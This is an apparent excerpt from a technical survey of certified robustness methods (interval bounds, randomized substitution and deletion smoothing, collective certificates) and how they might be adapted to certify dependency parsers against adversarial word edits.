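Interval bound propagation computes limits on a network's output directly. Jia and colleagues find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate among the vectors of all the words allowed at a position. They then calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each part of the network could produce. When two numbers are multiplied, the smallest and largest possible results are among the four products of the endpoints of their ranges. For the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, a word's probability is highest when its own score is at its maximum and all the others are at their minimum.

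The resulting ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Suppose a word has two allowed choices with the vectors (1, 4) and (3, 2), and the network adds the two coordinates. The sum is 5 for either choice. The interval method allows the first coordinate to be anything from 1 to 3 and the second anything from 2 to 4, so it returns a range of 3 to 7.

Jia and colleagues included the worst-case bound in the training objective to make the ranges narrower. They started with small intervals and widened them during training. The resulting models judged whether film reviews were positive with 75 percent accuracy on adversarially chosen word substitutions, compared with 8 percent after normal training and 35 percent after training on extra altered texts. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same technique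 to character and synonym replacements.

For a parser, one would need a range for every arc score. In a 20-word sentence, each word has 20 possible heads, counting the root, so there are 400 scores. One could then set the arcs of F(x) to their lower limits and all other arcs to their upper limits, and run the tree search again. If the search still returned F(x), no allowed edit could change the tree. The biaffine parser that Zheng and colleagues attacked computes its scores with LSTMs (networks that read a sentence word by word), linear layers and products. Jia and colleagues give interval formulas for all of these.

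This method would overstate the threat from an attacker who can replace only a few words, because the intervals let every word change at once. With three candidates for each of 12 words, they cover 4¹², or about 16.8 million, sentences instead of the 6,570 with at most three replacements. An evaluator could compute the bounds separately for each of the 220 choices of three words, which would give narrower intervals overall than letting all 12 change.

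Larger networks are a more serious obstacle. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) got no usable result from the interval method with BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) certified some classifiers against syntactically coherent replacements of a single word, but left networks with attention, such as BERT, for later work. Interval bounds are therefore more realistic for parsers with fixed word vectors such as GloVe, the kind of parser Wang and colleagues found easiest to attack.

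### Random substitution

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, treats the classifier as a black box, so the number of layers does not matter. It replaces every word with one drawn at random from a set of up to 100 similar words, classifies the result, and repeats this many times. It then returns the most frequent class.

If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the two words' sets of random replacements overlap, so the votes cannot change very much. Let q be the smallest share of a word's set that any of its synonyms also has in its own set. For an attacker who can replace R words, take the R words with the lowest overlaps, q₁ to q_R. The probability of any class can then change by at most

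Q = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R.

The prediction is safe if the most frequent class leads the next by more than 2Q. With three replacements and an overlap of 95 percent for each word, Q is 0.143, so the lead must exceed 28.5 percentage points. With six replacements, it must exceed 53 points.

Ye and colleagues certified that a BERT-based classifier would label 87.35 percent of film reviews correctly even if an attacker could replace every word with a synonym. Under an existing attack, an ordinary BERT classifier labeled 20.1 percent correctly. The method works less well on some texts, such as Amazon reviews, where a smaller network had a certified accuracy of 24.92 percent, compared with 14 percent for the interval method.

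For a parser, the simplest adaptation would treat each whole tree as a class. A sentence has so many possible trees that the votes may scatter. If each head stayed the same in 97 percent of the random versions, independently of the others, a 20-word tree would stay the same in 54 percent of them and a 40-word tree in 30 percent. The longer tree would lead by 28.5 points only if no other tree got more than about 1 percent of the votes.

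It would be easier to certify that the tree changes only a little. The limit Q applies to any yes-or-no property of the output, including whether a tree is within R heads of a chosen tree, so Q could replace the Gaussian bound in center smoothing. With Q = 0.143, slightly more than 64 percent of the sampled trees would have to be within R heads of the chosen tree to guarantee that more than half still are after an attack. This would work well only if random synonyms left most attachments unchanged.

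### Random deletion

Ye and colleagues' guarantee does not cover an attacker who inserts a word. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, therefore delete words at random instead of replacing them. Their classifier sees what remains of the text, and the most frequent class over many random deletions is the answer. If p is the probability of deleting each word, and μ₁ and μ₂ are a lower bound on the top class's probability and an upper bound on the runner-up's, the answer is safe against r insertions, deletions or replacements, where

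r = ⌊log_p (1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2)⌋,

and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.8, μ₁ = 0.95 and μ₂ = 0.03, r is 2. Even if every vote went to the same class, r could not exceed 3 at this deletion rate. It could reach 6 if the method deleted 90 percent of the words and 13 if it deleted 95 percent.

Deleting most of the words reduces the accuracy of topic classification surprisingly little. In news articles averaging 38 words, Huang and colleagues deleted 80 percent of the words and still classified 93.33 percent of the articles correctly, compared with 94.84 percent without deletion. The median certified radius was two edits.

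Deletion causes the same problem for a parser as masking. At a deletion rate of 80 percent, a word and its correct head both survive in only 4 percent of the samples. Lowering the rate to 50 percent raises this to only 25 percent, and the formula then allows at most one edit. *AdaptDel* adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text, since longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their words. This greatly increases the number of texts that a certificate covers in some classification tasks, but it does not restore the missing heads.

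### Newer certificates and their cost

Recent work has extended these methods mostly within classification. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies class labels from large language models by masking random words and substituting similar ones. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers inputs that combine text with another kind of data, and *S-GBT* (2026) provides another certificate for word substitution. There seems to be no published certificate for a dependency parser.

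Methods based on random edits require a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 random samples to choose a class and another 4,000 to compute its certified radius. For the 20-word sentence with three candidates per word, parsing all 6,570 edited versions would take only slightly more computation. Checking them all would also give an exact result for the original parser, whereas certificates from random edits apply to a modified model whose output is decided by vote.

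In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) reduce the computation needed by calibrating a lightweight test against a computationally intensive certificate, without training a new model. The test approves or rejects a prediction based on one random version of the input. It can make mistakes, but they limit the average share of inputs that it approves even though an attack has changed the prediction. They tested it on the same kind of news articles, with CERT-ED as the certificate.

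| Certified radius | CERT-ED | Cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

The low-compute test covers only insertions. Its guarantee is also weaker than the usual kind of certificate because it applies to an average over many inputs rather than to each input the test approves.

Although few articles are certified at larger radii, attacks would not necessarily succeed on all the others. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that these certificates are sound but not complete, meaning that every certified prediction is safe but uncertified ones may be safe too. A failed certificate is therefore as inconclusive as a failed attack. Using certificates and attacks together gives a range for the share of sentences that are robust. If a certificate covers 40 percent of sentences and attacks succeed on 35 percent,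 that share is between 40 and 65 percent, because the status of the remaining 25 percent is unknown.

### Many heads but only one edited sentence

A certificate for a parser could also treat each word's head as a separate prediction. If it covers 17 of 20 heads, at most three can change, and if it covers all 20, the whole output is safe. Methods that rely on sampling need a stricter guarantee for each head. If the evaluator adds up the chances of error, 99 percent confidence in all 20 heads together requires 99.95 percent confidence in each one.

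Counting the uncertified heads can greatly overstate the damage an attack can do. Suppose an attacker may replace one word, and that replacing "stock" could change one head, "ripped" another, and "link" a third. All three heads are uncertified, but if each replacement changes only one of them, the attacker can change at most one.

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, address this problem for models that label all the points in a network at once. They combine the certificates for individual labels to calculate how many labels an attacker could change with a single altered input. On one dataset, this raised the average number of feature changes they could certify from 7 to 351. They mention part-of-speech tagging and recognizing names in text as tasks with the same structure.

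*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) writes the attacker's goal as a minimum over all allowed inputs of the number of predictions that stay the same. For a parser, that would be

min over x' with σ(x', x) ≤ ε of [n − d(F(x), F(x'))],

where d is the number of changed heads. A lower limit on this minimum is a limit on how far the tree can move, which is what the two-bound definition requires.

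The large improvement that Schuchardt and colleagues found depends on locality: each prediction uses only a small part of the input. A neural parser usually reads the whole sentence before scoring any arc, and Zheng and colleagues showed that editing one phrase can cause errors in another. The method would therefore need either a parser that limits how far an edit's effects can spread or another way to show that some edits cannot affect certain heads.

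### When a certificate guarantees a mistake

A certificate covers only the changes that σ and ε allow. A proof about synonym replacements does not cover inserted words, and even a proof about all single-word replacements does not cover replacing two words. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

A certificate for a parser can also cover too many replacements. Suppose it proves that F(x') = F(x) for every replacement of a single word in "I am a writer". One of these replaces "am" with "fire", which changes the correct tree. Since the parser returns the same tree for both sentences, it must be wrong about at least one of them. The certificate therefore rules out adversarial examples under the prediction-change definition but proves that one exists under the error-region definition.

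The same problem arises with exhaustive checking. If a filter let through a tree-changing edit only once in every thousand sentences, the set of 6,570 would still contain about seven sentences whose correct tree had changed. A parser must return the original gold tree every time to pass the check, so it would have to parse those seven sentences incorrectly.

*On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (2021), which studies programs that translate questions into a formal language, includes both requirements in its definition. An altered question must be close to the original, and an oracle (an ideal judge) must confirm that the correct output is the same. Certificates for text classifiers usually prove that the classifier's prediction stays the same for every close input, and assume that the correct label does too.

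For some sets of edits, a person can supply the correct trees. Zhang and colleagues' 100 versions of "What does [name] like?", for example, all share one correct tree. If a parser returned that tree for all 100, it would have no adversarial examples in this set under any of the three definitions.
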